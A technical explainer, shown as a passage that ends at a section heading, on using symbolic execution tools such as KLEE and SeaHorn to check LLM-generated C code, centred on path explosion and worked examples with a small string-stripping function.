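# Symbolic execution as a check on LLM-generated code: path explosion and the choice of property

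## What symbolic execution is, and how KLEE and SeaHorn differ

Symbolic execution analyses a program by running it on symbols instead of actual inputs. An ordinary test runs the program on one input, such as the number 5, and shows what happens in that case. A symbolic run starts from a symbol that stands for every number the input could be, and the program's variables hold formulas over that symbol. Wherever the program could fail, a second program called a solver checks whether any value of the symbol would cause the failure and, if so, produces one.

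Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. Programmers use it to generate tests and find bugs. It belongs to formal verification, a wider field that aims to prove or refute a statement about a program, called a property, for all of the program's inputs. Examples of properties are "no write ever lands outside its array" and "the output is sorted". The term "symbolic execution" covers quite different tools, and KLEE and SeaHorn, two open-source tools for C programs, work on different principles. The difference matters for checking code from a large language model (LLM) because it determines how far a report of no violations can be trusted.

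### A function run on unknowns

Take a small C function that removes spaces from a text:

```c
int strip(const char *in, int n) {
    char out[8];
    int i, j = 0;
    for (i = 0; i != n; i++)
        if (in[i] != ' ')
            out[j++] = in[i];
    return j;
}
```

The text `in` has `n` characters. The counter `i` steps through them, and `j` counts the characters kept so far. The statement `out[j++] = in[i]` writes a character at position `j` of `out` and then increases `j` by one. This program returns only the count, though a real one would go on to use `out`. The array `out` has room for eight characters, at positions 0 to 7, but the code never compares `j` with 8.

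Suppose `n` is fixed at 2 and the two characters, a and b, are symbolic values, unknowns that stand for every value the input could take. The loop test `i != n` first compares 0 with 2, both ordinary numbers, so it has only one outcome and the run enters the loop. The next test compares a with a space. Since a could be anything, the run forks into two copies. One copy assumes that a is not a space, writes a into `out[0]` and raises `j` to 1, while the other assumes that a is a space and leaves `out` and `j` unchanged. In the second round, each copy forks again on the same test of b. Then `i` reaches 2, the loop test fails in all four copies, and the runs end.

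| Path condition | Contents of `out` | Result `j` | Inputs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≠ space and b ≠ space | a, b | 2 | 65,025 |
| a ≠ space and b = space | a | 1 | 255 |
| a = space and b ≠ space | b | 1 | 255 |
| a = space and b = space | nothing | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a path, one complete sequence of branch decisions through the program. The path condition is the formula an input must satisfy for the program to follow that path. With 8-bit characters there are 65,536 possible two-character texts, and each satisfies exactly one of the four conditions. A tester who drew texts at random would be unlikely to reach the last row, but symbolic execution reaches it as easily as the others.

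King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, represented symbolic runs as an execution tree and showed that every finished path has at least one real input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths.

### The query to the solver

The tool forks a run at a branch only if both directions are possible. It takes the path condition so far, P, and the test at the branch, Q, and checks whether "P and Q" has a solution and whether "P and not Q" does. If both do, the run forks. If only one does, the run continues in that direction and P stays the same. For example, if `strip` checked `in[0]` again after the loop, P would already determine the result, so the run would not fork again.

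An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver answers these queries. It decides whether a formula over integers, bit-vectors or arrays has a solution, and gives one if so. A bit-vector is a number as the machine stores it, in a fixed number of bits. The older and simpler SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables, so a tool that relies on one must first break all arithmetic down into single bits.

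The tool looks for bugs with the same kind of query. Before each write to `out`, it adds the condition that `j` lies outside 0 to 7 and checks for a solution. No solution exists when `n` = 2. When `n` = 9, all nine characters are non-spaces on one path, and at the ninth write on that path `j` is 8, one place past the end. Any solution of that path condition, such as a string of nine x's, is a counterexample, meaning a concrete input that violates the property.

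Each query covers all the values on a path, so it can catch errors that tests miss even when they run every line. In an example from the slide deck *KLEE intro and demo*, a function holds the array {3, 1, 0, 4}, reduces its input k to a number from 0 to 3, and returns `a[a[k]]`. The code has no branches, so tests with k = 0, 1 and 2 run every line, and they all pass. With k = 3, the inner lookup gives 4, so the outer one reads `a[4]`, which is past the end of the array. KLEE reports this error.

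Results also depend on how closely the formula matches the machine's arithmetic. Over ordinary integers, 2y = 12 has only the solution 6, but in 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, −2,147,483,642 is also a solution. King ignored overflow and assumed integers of any size. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009), which introduced the checker ESBMC, describes both choices: bit-vectors can match C's behaviour precisely, while plain numbers make the result independent of the binary representation but can make it imprecise where arithmetic is involved.

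### From EFFIGY to concolic testing

King and colleagues at IBM began work in 1973 on EFFIGY, an interactive system for a small language in the style of PL/I. Because the execution tree of most programs is infinite, EFFIGY let the user choose a branch at each fork by typing "go true" or "go false", and save the state to explore the other branch later. King acknowledged that deciding which branches are possible requires theorem proving, and that no mechanical procedure can do all of it, even for modest programming languages.

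Better solvers reduced that difficulty but did not remove it. Gurfinkel's lecture slides, *Symbolic Execution* (2020), date the field to a 1975 conference where King presented the approach and Boyer, Elspas and Levitt presented a similar system called SELECT. Gurfinkel credits the boom of the 2000s to SAT and SMT solvers, which made constraint solving widely available and the old algorithms practical.

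*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes one of two tools from that year that mixed symbolic runs with ordinary ones. It runs the program on a random input and records the symbolic condition at each branch. It then negates the last condition, solves the resulting constraints for a new input, and runs the program again. For `strip` with `n` = 2, a random first input of "qz" gives the conditions a ≠ space and b ≠ space. Negating the second condition yields "q" followed by a space. Both outcomes for b have now been tried, so the search backs up and negates the condition on a, which yields two spaces. A last negation yields a space followed by some other character, so four runs cover the four paths.

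DART does much better than random testing when few inputs satisfy a branch condition. A random 32-bit input has one chance in 2³² of satisfying `x == 10`, but the solver finds the value at once. When a formula is too hard to solve, for example because the program multiplies two unknowns, DART substitutes the concrete value from the current run and records that its search is no longer complete. Every error it reports comes from an actual execution. Godefroid and colleagues ran it on oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, and found ways to crash 65% of its roughly 600 externally visible functions.

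Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) extended the method in *CUTE* to inputs built from pointers, such as linked lists, and named it concolic, from "concrete" and "symbolic". They credit Larson and Austin with first combining the two.

### KLEE: a separate state for every path

KLEE works most like the hand trace of `strip`. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (*KLEE*, 2008) built it as an interpreter for LLVM bitcode, the intermediate code that the LLVM compiler tools produce between source and machine code. For each path in progress, KLEE keeps a state containing the registers, stack, heap, current position in the program and path condition. At a branch with two possible outcomes, it clones the state. When a path ends or hits an error, KLEE solves the path condition and saves the solution to a file as a test.

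The user writes a harness, which calls the function under test and defines the allowed inputs. For `strip`, the harness would declare an array of two characters, mark it as symbolic and call `strip(in, 2)`. KLEE's *Tutorial One* uses such a harness for a function that returns the sign of a number. KLEE finds three paths and generates three tests, with the inputs 0, 16843009 and −2147483648. The user can then replay these tests on the natively compiled program.

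KLEE's alarms are easy to trust because they can be replayed: by design, the unmodified program follows the same path as KLEE did and hits the same bug. Cadar and colleagues acknowledge that false positives have occurred in practice, because of non-deterministic programs and faults in KLEE or its models of the operating system. They demonstrate KLEE on `tr`, a small text utility from the MINIX system. In two minutes KLEE generated 37 tests that covered every executable statement, and it found a buffer overflow that the arguments `[ "" ""` trigger. Across 452 programs it found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in the heavily tested GNU Coreutils for more than 15 years.

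KLEE is still widely used. According to the announcement of the October 2026 KLEE workshop, the 2008 paper has more than 4,000 citations and over 100 people have contributed to the code.

### CBMC and ESBMC: all paths up to a bound in one formula

Instead of forking, a bounded model checker copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, called the loop bound, and translates the resulting loop-free program into a formula. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey partly written by the lead developer of the ESBMC tool, describes how the checker adds the negated property to this formula and passes it to a SAT or SMT solver, where any solution is a counterexample.

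For `strip` with two rounds, write [a ≠ space] for the number that is 1 if a is not a space and 0 if it is. Then the successive values of `j` are

j₀ = 0, j₁ = j₀ + [a ≠ space], j₂ = j₁ + [b ≠ space],

and a write lands past the end of `out` exactly when

(a ≠ space and j₀ ≥ 8) or (b ≠ space and j₁ ≥ 8).

This has no solution, since j₀ is 0 and j₁ is at most 1. One query covers all four paths because j₁ represents the outcome of both branches at once. With nine rounds, the formula gains a last case, "ninth character ≠ space and j₈ ≥ 8", which the solver can satisfy only by making all nine characters non-spaces. The tool no longer keeps a separate state for each combination of branches, but the solver still has to sort through the combinations.

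This method checks executions only up to a bound. If the harness leaves `n` free and the tool unrolls the loop only twice, the formula doesn't include the error in the ninth round. *CBMC* (2023), an overview of the best-known tool of this type, therefore refers to proving assertions safe "under a given bound". ESBMC began in 2009 with CBMC's front end, but translated programs for SMT solvers instead of to SAT. It has since added k-induction, which can take a proof past the bound.

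*Symbolic Computation via Program Transformation* (2018) puts CBMC and KLEE in the same "interpretation-based school" because both interpret the program symbolically. It also notes that CBMC, unlike KLEE, stores a single formula for the entire set of reachable states.

### SeaHorn: rules in place of runs

SeaHorn is a verification framework, not a path-by-path engine like KLEE. *The SeaHorn Verification Framework* (Gurfinkel, Kahsai and colleagues, 2015) describes three layers. A front end compiles the program to LLVM bitcode and simplifies it. A middle layer turns the bitcode into constrained Horn clauses, which are logical rules of the form "if these facts and this constraint hold, then that fact holds". A back end, by default a solver called Spacer, looks for a solution to the rules.

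One rule for `strip` would be that if the loop can start a round with counters i and j, i differs from n, and the next character is not a space, then the loop can start a round with i + 1 and j + 1. Another rule covers spaces, and another makes any write with j at 8 or more an error. A solution is a relation between i, j and n that satisfies all the rules and makes the error unreachable. This relation is a loop invariant, meaning that it is true on entry to the loop and every round preserves it, so it holds however often the loop runs. A solution exists if the harness limits `n` to the range 0 to 8, but not if `n` is unrestricted, because then the error can occur.

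Some of the confusion between SeaHorn and KLEE comes from SeaHorn's own vocabulary. Its middle layer executes instructions symbolically, one at a time, to write the rules. Its project page also lists "SMT-based Bounded Model Checking (i.e., symbolic execution)" as a feature, next to the Horn-clause method, which the page describes as invariant inference. Users can switch on the bounded mode as an alternative to that method. *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM* presented a new engine for this mode in 2022, and the slides for that paper list the familiar steps of cutting the loops at a bound, generating a condition in SMT form, and solving it. SeaHorn can therefore work much as CBMC does. KLEE produces a set of tests, one for each path, which SeaHorn does not do in either mode.

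KLEE is also easier to start using for someone with a folder of generated C files. SeaHorn's developers describe it as a research framework and warn that it is not an "out-of-the-box" analysis tool.

### Pass, violation and unknown

A verifier gives one of three answers: a pass if it found that the property holds, a violation with a counterexample, or unknown if it could not decide. In practice, a run that exhausts its time or memory also counts as unknown. *SeaHorn: A Framework for Verifying C Programs*, the tool's entry for a verification competition, labels these answers TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. On the command line, SeaHorn prints `unsat` for a pass and `sat` for a violation, because the query is whether the program can reach an error. KLEE does not give a verdict of this kind. If it finishes every path without an error, the result amounts to a pass for the inputs that the harness allowed.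 If it runs out of time, it reports how many paths it left incomplete.

A sound pass guarantees only that no violation exists under the stated assumptions. All three kinds of tool would correctly pass `strip` for `n` = 2, but the function would still overflow on a text of nine letters. The encoding can also introduce assumptions. The 2015 version of SeaHorn uses mathematical integers, so its proofs assume that counters never wrap around.

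The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a reported violation that cannot happen in real use. Gurfinkel and colleagues used SeaHorn to prove that mnav, autopilot software of about 160,000 lines, has no buffer overflows. An analyser from NASA Ames, which uses coarser approximations, had left warnings on 4.7% of the 607 checks in one version of the same code. If SeaHorn's proof is right, all of those warnings were false, and an engineer without the proof would have had to check them by hand.

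### Why generated code invites the check

A language model can write functions like `strip` faster than anyone can read them. A tired reviewer could easily approve `strip`, because it compiles and gives the right count for every short text, and its fault is a missing comparison, which is harder to spot than a wrong one. As models write more of a project's code, people eventually cannot review all of it carefully enough to catch such faults. A solver applies the same check no matter how many functions it has already checked, and adding machines makes it possible to run more checks.

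The solver needs a property to check. The rules of C supply one for `strip`, that it never writes outside `out`. Somebody has to write down the requirement that the function keep every non-space character in the original order before any of these tools can check it. King presented symbolic execution in 1976 as an aid for programs without a formal specification. Code from a language model usually comes with an English prompt, which no solver can take as a property.

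## Why the number of paths explodes

`strip` has four paths on a text of two characters, and each further character doubles that number. Researchers call such growth path explosion. It is often exponential and sometimes has no limit. Fifty years after King's paper, *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the main obstacle to using KLEE and similar tools on large programs.

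### Counting the paths of `strip`

If a run passes k branches and each can go either way regardless of the others, every branch doubles the number of paths, giving 2^k paths, which is over a billion for k = 30. Branches that test the same value usually depend on each other, which lowers the count. For example, the tests x > 0, x > 10 and x > 20 have eight combinations of outcomes, but only four can occur, because a number above 20 is also above 10, and a number above 10 is also above 0. The solver rules out the other four.

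The tests in `strip` are independent, since each looks at a different character. Assume for now that `out` is large enough that no path ends early in an overflow. A text of fixed length n then gives 2^n paths, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. Exploring them all with symbolic execution is far less work than trying all 2^160 possible texts of twenty 8-bit characters, but it is still too much.

If the harness leaves the length unknown, anywhere from 0 to N, the loop test `i != n` forks too. In every round one copy assumes that the text ends here and another carries on. The paths for the different lengths add up to

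1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^N = 2^(N+1) − 1,

which is 2,097,151 for N = 20. With no upper limit on n there are infinitely many paths. Strictly speaking, a C `int` on most machines stops at 2,147,483,647, so the number is finite, but it has more than 600 million digits.

With the real eight-character buffer, a path ends as soon as it tries to keep a ninth character. For n = 20, 263,950 paths keep at most eight characters and finish normally, while 167,960 end in an overflow. The bug cuts the total by more than half, to 431,910. All 167,960 failures have the same cause, and a tool needs to find only one of them to report the bug. Proving a corrected version safe is harder, because the tool has to finish every path.

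A loop can also have infinitely many paths without exponential growth. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) gives the example of a loop that reads a new number in each round and continues while the number is positive. The path that leaves after k rounds has the condition

α₁ > 0 and … and αₖ > 0 and αₖ₊₁ ≤ 0,

where the α's are the numbers read. There is only one such path for each k, so ten more rounds cost ten more paths. But k has no upper limit, and the search never finishes.

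### Sorting, recursion and pointers

Sorting is worse than `strip`, because n distinct values can arrive in n! orders, and a program that sorts by comparing and swapping has to follow a different path for each. If two orders took the same path, the program would rearrange both in the same way, and at least one result would be wrong. Five values give 120 paths and ten give 3,628,800.

In recursive code, how fast the number of paths grows depends heavily on how many further calls each call makes. In *Interprocedural Path Complexity Analysis*, Kaniyur, Cavalcante-Studart and colleagues (2024) count the paths of a function that tests for palindromes by comparing the outer two characters and then calling itself on the rest. Each call either stops, in one of two ways, or makes one further call, so the number of paths grows only in proportion to the depth. If a function instead visits both children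 of every node in a binary tree whose shape is unknown, it has at least one path for each possible shape. Three nodes allow five shapes, and ten nodes allow 16,796.

Symbolic execution can fork even where the source has no `if`. When a program reads or writes through a pointer that could refer to any of N objects, KLEE clones the state N times, once per object. Three accesses through unrelated pointers with ten possible targets each would produce 1,000 states. Cadar and colleagues accepted this because in most programs they tested, a symbolic pointer could refer to only one object.

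Library functions hide forks as well. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a simplified piece of libtiff, a library for reading TIFF images. One condition uses C's `strcmp` to check whether the file's byte-order marker is "II" or "MM". `strcmp` compares strings byte by byte, and the engine forks inside it at each position where a mismatch could occur. The code then reads a 16-bit number from the file and uses it as a loop bound. Only 23 directory entries fit into the 300-byte test file, but the number can be as high as 65,535, and the engine can exhaust its resources in that loop before it reaches the code after it.

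### Hard queries, outside code and state explosion

A symbolic run may also time out for reasons other than path explosion. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, lists solver difficulties and the modelling of the program's environment as problems alongside path explosion. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) distinguishes failures of symbolic reasoning, which produce wrong test cases, from path explosion, which uses up time and computing resources. The distinction matters because a better search order does not help when the solver cannot solve a formula.

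Take this line, where `sha256` is a standard cryptographic hash function and the comparison counts as one branch:

```c
if (sha256(x) == h) fail();
```

The hash function applies a fixed sequence of operations to an input of fixed length, with no branches on the data, so there are at most two paths. But to decide whether the program can fail, the solver has to find an input with a given hash, which SHA-256 was designed to make infeasible. Multiplying unknowns causes a milder version of this problem. The libtiff code multiplies the image's width, height and other fields to get a buffer size, and later queries about that size are much harder to solve than queries about sums.

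`strip` is at the opposite extreme. Each condition concerns a single character, so every query is easy and there are simply too many of them. A programmer can even exchange one difficulty for the other by rewriting the loop body:

```c
out[j] = in[i];
j += (in[i] != ' ');
```

A comparison in C gives 1 or 0, so if `out` has room for n characters, this version keeps the same characters and returns the same count. It doesn't branch on the characters, so a fixed n gives one path instead of 2^n. But `j` is now a formula over all the earlier characters, so the solver has to handle writes to unknown positions. Zhu and colleagues point out that equivalent implementations can differ both in their branches and in the constraints they create.

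In early runs, KLEE spent 92% of its running time in the solver, until Cadar and colleagues added two optimisations. One sends the solver only those constraints that share variables with the query, directly or through other constraints. The other stores earlier answers and reuses them. For example, if a set of constraints has no solution, any larger set that contains it has none either. Together, the optimisations cut the average number of queries in a test workload from 13,717 to 699 and the time from 300 seconds to 20, but left the number of paths unchanged.

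Code outside the analysed program causes trouble of another kind:

```c
if (write(fd, buf, 1) < 0) recover();
```

Again there are two paths and the formula is trivial. But if the tool passes the call to the real operating system and the disk has space, the write succeeds and the tool never explores the path that calls `recover`. KLEE therefore replaces about 40 system calls with models written in C, which can also simulate failures. For `pwd`, which prints the current directory, simulated failures raised line coverage from 21.2% to 72.6%. When a program calls a function that has no model, KLEE tries the native version and may have to replace symbolic values with concrete ones. KLEE's tutorial *Testing Coreutils* warns that newer compilers can trigger this without the user noticing, by swapping the printing function `fprintf` for a variant KLEE does not model.

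State explosion is the corresponding problem in classical model checking, where a tool visits every state a program can reach. A state is a position in the code together with the values of all variables. A loop that counts from zero to four billion, with no input, has one path and four billion states. Paths can also outnumber states. If a checker tracked only the counters `i` and `j` in `strip`, it would find 231 pairs of values at the top of the loop for n = 20, because many of the million paths arrive at the same pair. Methods that merge paths take advantage of this. The terms are easy to confuse, since *Symbolic Execution in Practice* uses "path explosion" and "state space explosion" for the same thing, and KLEE calls a path in progress a state.

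### KLEE on Coreutils in 2008

In the classic 2008 test of symbolic execution on real programs, Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE on all 89 stand-alone programs in GNU Coreutils 6.10, the basic command-line tools of most Linux systems, such as `ls` and `sort`. The tools had about 61,000 lines of code and shared another 80,000 lines of library code. KLEE ran on each program for about an hour, with up to three short symbolic arguments and a few bytes of symbolic file data. For eight programs with poor results, the researchers allowed more or longer inputs. They changed the source of only one program, `sort`, to shrink a buffer that was too large for the solver to handle.

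KLEE's tests covered 84.5% of all lines in the tools, and 90.9% of the lines in the average tool. The developers' own test suite, written over fifteen years, covered 67.7% of all lines. KLEE also found ten bugs, most of them memory errors that crash the program. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favors KLEE in one respect, because developers' tests usually check that the output is correct, whereas KLEE looked only for low-level errors and failed assertions.

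In the same runs, under a one-gigabyte memory limit, the average program peaked at 51,385 simultaneous states, and `hostid`, which does little more than print a number identifying the machine, peaked at 95,982. When time ran out, roughly 30% of the states KLEE had created were still unfinished. The share of paths left unexplored was probably far larger, since each unfinished state could have forked many more times.

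### High line coverage from few paths

A set of tests can cover 90% of a program's lines but follow only a tiny fraction of its paths. A single test of `strip`, with the letter a followed by a space as input, executes every line and takes both outcomes of both branches, but it follows only one path and doesn't trigger the overflow. Each new `if` adds a line or two to cover, but it can double the number of paths. Covering every reachable line never takes more tests than the program has lines.

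KLEE's figures follow this pattern. With simulated failures turned off, it saved only 3,321 tests for the 89 programs, an average of 37 per program, because it kept a test only when a path reached a new statement or branch. In the *Testing Coreutils* tutorial, KLEE explores 25 paths through `echo`, which prints its arguments, when given one symbolic argument of three characters. With up to two arguments of up to four characters each, it explores almost ten thousand paths, but 57 tests cover all the code those paths reach.

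Some bugs appear only when execution reaches a line by a particular path. One of the ten bugs that Cadar and colleagues found was in `pr`, which lays out files for printing. The faulty lines calculate how many characters to write when the program expands a tab. They work as long as a position counter is positive, so a test with ordinary text would cover them and pass. But backspaces in the input can push the counter below zero, and then the program writes past the end of its buffer.

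### Later counts, and predictions from program structure

Later measurements confirm that short programs can have many paths. Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, ran KLEE on 100 small C programs from a public collection of algorithms. The programs averaged under 16 lines and about 25 paths, but one 15-line program had 1,002 paths and a 13-line program had 180. Busse, Nowack and Cadar (2020), in *Running symbolic execution forever*, analysed larger programs, 93 Linux applications, using a version of KLEE they built to store its progress on disk so that it doesn't stop when memory runs out. After days of analysis, it was still finding new paths.

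Symbolic execution can explore every path when the target is small. *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) reports exploring all 1,459 paths of a controller for a simple data connection between chips. For large programs, nobody knows the total number of paths, so researchers report how many a tool explored rather than what share.

An estimate of the growth rate is easier to get. *Metrinome*, a 2021 tool paper by Bessler, Cordova and colleagues, calculates it from the control-flow graph, a diagram of which piece of code can follow which. The tool counts the routes from start to exit with at most n steps and derives a formula for how that number grows with n. Kaniyur and colleagues do this count by hand for a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, whose loop contains an `if` and `else`. As the permitted length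 increases, they get 1, 3, 7 and 15 routes. These are the values of 2^(N+1) − 1 for N = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same as for `strip`, because both functions have two ways through each round of the loop.

Bessler and colleagues compared Metrinome's predictions with KLEE's behaviour on 29 C functions. The predicted type of growth (constant, a particular power of n, or exponential) matched the curve that best fitted KLEE's path counts for 22 functions and was too high for the other seven. Metrinome overestimates because the graph includes routes that no input can follow. For a function that reverses the digits of an integer, it predicts steady growth, but KLEE stops at 11 paths because a 32-bit integer has at most ten digits, so the loop runs between zero and ten times.

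Kaniyur and colleagues extended the method to functions that call one another. They could run KLEE on only 57 of their 79 test functions, because the solver could not handle some of the constraints, such as complex floating-point arithmetic. For 53 of the 57, the predicted growth in the number of paths matched or exceeded the growth measured with KLEE.

The 2021 results also show how little a more familiar measure reveals about path counts. Cyclomatic complexity is, for ordinary code, the number of branch decisions in a function plus one. In this selection from the results of Bessler and colleagues, n is the number of branches that KLEE may pass on a path:

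| Function | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Growth of KLEE's path count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest of three numbers | 9 | 5 | constant, 5 paths |
| Check that an array is sorted | 9 | 3 | n |
| Largest element of an array | 8 | 3 | 1.41^n |
| Bubble sort | 13 | 4 | 1.55^n |
| Heap sort | 62 | 20 | 1.72^n |

The sortedness check, the search for the largest element and `strip` all have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. The check can stop at the first pair that is out of order, so each position adds one path. The search has to continue whether or not the current element is the largest so far, so its paths double in every round. Each round has two branches, the loop test and the comparison, so the number of paths grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, per branch.

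### Path counts in generated code

No published study appears to have compared the number of paths in programs written by language models with the number in human programs for the same tasks. The nearest evidence is about cyclomatic complexity. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 280,518 C functions from public repositories and had three models write a new version of each from its description. The human versions had an average complexity of 5.97, while the models' versions averaged 4.68, 3.21 and 1.99. The models were fairly small or old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

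Other comparisons are less uniform. *code_transformed* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested wrote less complex C and C++ code than humans did, but that all of them wrote more complex Python. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), a study of code for Microsoft's .NET platform, found that different models' solutions to the same task had similar complexity, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.69, and concluded that task difficulty affects complexity more than the choice of model does.

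Even a reliable difference in complexity would not show that the models' code has far fewer paths. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are simpler because they leave out error handling, edge cases and parameter validation. Such checks often return immediately when they fail, so each adds about one path, while a branch inside a loop can double the number of paths with each iteration. Omitting five such checks would lower a function's complexity score by five but remove only about five paths.

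Instructions can also change the score. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave coding agents automatic reports on overly complex functions while they wrote Python. On one benchmark, the share of complexity in functions scoring above 10 ranged from 0.046 to 0.696 across four models without the reports, and fell almost to zero for all four with them. Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, and total branching fell by only 14–21% for three of the models. Splitting a function doesn't reduce the number of paths in symbolic execution, because the tool follows every call and forks at the same branches as before.

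Timeouts on generated code are also weak evidence, since a hard query can cause them as easily as a large number of paths. Comparing human and generated code directly would not be difficult, because Metrinome needs only the control-flow graph, and Improta and colleagues have already published matching human and machine versions of their C functions.

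## Ways to explore fewer paths

A faster engine helps little when the number of paths grows exponentially. KLEE interprets a program one instruction at a time. *Compiling Parallel Symbolic Execution with Continuations* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents GenSym, which instead translates the program into C++ code that performs the symbolic execution. On 20 test programs, GenSym ran 4.6 times as fast as KLEE on average, not counting time in the solver, and 9.4 times as fast when it ran paths in parallel. But each additional character doubles the number of paths through `strip`, so a tool that is 9.4 times as fast can handle only about three more characters in the same time. Handling longer texts requires running fewer paths, or at least running the useful ones first.

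### Search heuristics

A search heuristic is a rule for choosing which unfinished path to continue next. It determines which paths the engine has run by the time it has to stop, but doesn't change the total number of paths.

The choice can matter a great deal even for `strip`. A depth-first search follows one path to its end before it backs up to the last fork. On a 20-character text, if such a search always tries "not a space" first, its first path overflows `out`. If it always tries "space" first, it doesn't find the overflow until the 512th path. A search that picks a side at random at each fork has about a 75% chance of finding the overflow on its first path. With nine characters, however, only one path in 512 overflows, so a random search usually needs many attempts.

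Cadar and colleagues made KLEE alternate between two rules for choosing which state to run next. Under the first, KLEE walks down the execution tree from the root and picks a side at random at each fork. This favours states with few forks behind them, so a loop that forks in every round can't keep the search from the rest of the program. The second rule favours states close to code that no test has reached yet. *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) points out that a search of this second kind also avoids states deep inside loops. That usually helps, but it makes the bug in `strip` harder to find, because two characters are enough to cover every line and the overflow comes in the ninth round.

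A search heuristic doesn't make the check less reliable if the engine eventually finishes every path. If the engine stops early, the user gets tests and perhaps finds some bugs, but can't conclude that the code passes the check.

### State merging

State merging replaces several states at the same point in the program with a single one. After the first round of `strip`, one state has a ≠ space and `j` = 1, and the other has a = space and `j` = 0. The engine can combine them by writing `j` as an if-then-else expression. In the notation ite(c, p, q), the value is p if c is true and q otherwise:

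j₁ = ite(a ≠ space, 1, 0)

j₂ = ite(b ≠ space, j₁ + 1, j₁)

The merged path condition is "a ≠ space or a = space", which is always true, so the engine can drop it. Each further character adds one line of the same form. After n rounds the engine has one state with n if-then-else expressions for `j`, instead of 2^n states. The size stays linear only if the engine stores each value of `j` once and refers back to it, because copying each value into both places where the next one uses it would double the expression in every round.

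The contents of `out` also become expressions. After two rounds, position 0 holds a if a is not a space, otherwise b if b is not a space, and otherwise its original value.

Merging states this way loses no information. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* contrasts it with abstract interpretation, a family of analyses that merge paths by approximating. Such an analysis might record only that `j` lies between 0 and 2, and would then have to allow for `j` = 2 even when `a` is a space, which the merged state above rules out.

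Merging shifts work to the solver. In a separate state, `j` is an ordinary number, and the engine can compare it with 8 without calling the solver. In the merged state, the same comparison requires a solver query about all the characters read so far, as in a bounded model checker's formula. Merging also produces fewer tests, because solving the merged state yields one input rather than one for each path.

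Kuznetsov and colleagues use `echo` to show how merging states can slow an analysis. The program skips its first argument if that argument is "-n", so the variable `arg`, which holds the position of the next argument to print, is 2 in one state and 1 in the other. If the engine merges the two, every later loop test and character access depends on an unknown position and requires the solver, so keeping them separate is faster. But with three arguments of up to ten characters each, the engine also reaches about a thousand states that differ only in a counter the program never uses again. Merging those adds almost no work and leaves two states.

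Their remedy is to estimate, before the run, how many extra queries each variable would cause if its value became symbolic. For `echo`, with each loop unrolled once and each branch assumed possible with probability 0.6, the estimate is 1.6 extra queries for `arg` and 1.32 for a flag that decides whether to print a final newline. The total number of expected queries is 2.92, and the engine doesn't merge two states if a variable that differs between them would cause more than half of that, or 1.46. A difference in `arg` therefore prevents a merge, but a difference in the flag does not. An error in the estimate can slow the run but can't make the engine miss a bug, because the engine covers every path whether or not it merges states.

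Merging also conflicts with search heuristics. It works best when all states reach a point in the program together, but a heuristic may leave some of them paused for hours. Kuznetsov and colleagues still use the heuristic to select states, but keep a short history of each one. When one state resembles an earlier stage of another, the engine runs it first until it catches up, then merges the two. On 96 Coreutils programs, the combined method was several orders of magnitude faster than previously published results, and the advantage grew exponentially with the size of the symbolic input.

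Other experiments with merging gave worse results. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which merging at every opportunity increased the total solving time for two of three programs. *Taming the Hydra* (2023) describes a benchmark where merging slowed the analysis because unknown memory addresses led to many more solver calls. The paper's method removes branches before the run starts, much like rewriting the loop body of `strip` in the previous section. On two benchmarks, it worked best combined with merging.

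The formula for a merged state also grows at least in proportion to the number of states merged, as *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) notes. As a remedy, the paper proposes finding groups of states whose path conditions follow a regular pattern and describing each group with a quantifier, such as "for every i below k". The path conditions of the number-reading loop in the previous section follow such a pattern.

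### Veritesting

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) merges paths more aggressively. Its system, MergePoint, starts by exploring one path at a time, like DART. When it reaches a branch that depends on an unknown, it looks ahead in the control-flow graph and translates all the paths through the nearby code into one formula. It stops at code that is hard to translate, such as a system call or a jump whose target depends on data, and continues from there path by path. It unrolls a loop as many times as a concrete run executed it, and keeps further iterations as a separate exit to explore later.

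Avgerinos and colleagues tested veritesting on a loop that closely resembles `strip`. The program counts the letter B in a text of 100 characters and fails if the count is exactly 75. About 2^78 of its 2^100 paths reach the failure, so a random path has roughly a one in four million chance of reaching it. KLEE and three other engines, including the one by Kuznetsov and colleagues with state merging, did not find the bug within an hour. MergePoint, which uses veritesting, found it and covered all paths in 47 seconds. Avgerinos and colleagues explain that the earlier state-merging method merges paths only when an opportunity arises during a run, while veritesting merges everything it can translate within a fixed distance.

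MergePoint works on compiled programs without their source code, so Avgerinos and colleagues could run it on 33,248 programs from Debian, a Linux distribution. They found 11,687 bugs in 4,379 applications. They counted a bug only if the generated input crashed the real program, and they treated crashes with the same chain of function calls as one bug. In 224 cases the input could overwrite the address of the next instruction, a common starting point for an attack, and they built working exploits for 152 of these.

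Veritesting sends the solver fewer formulas, but they are longer and harder to solve. When a tool follows single paths, most queries are easy. In Microsoft's SAGE, 99% took less than a second. With veritesting, the solver could still fail on a loop with complicated arithmetic.

### Function and loop summaries

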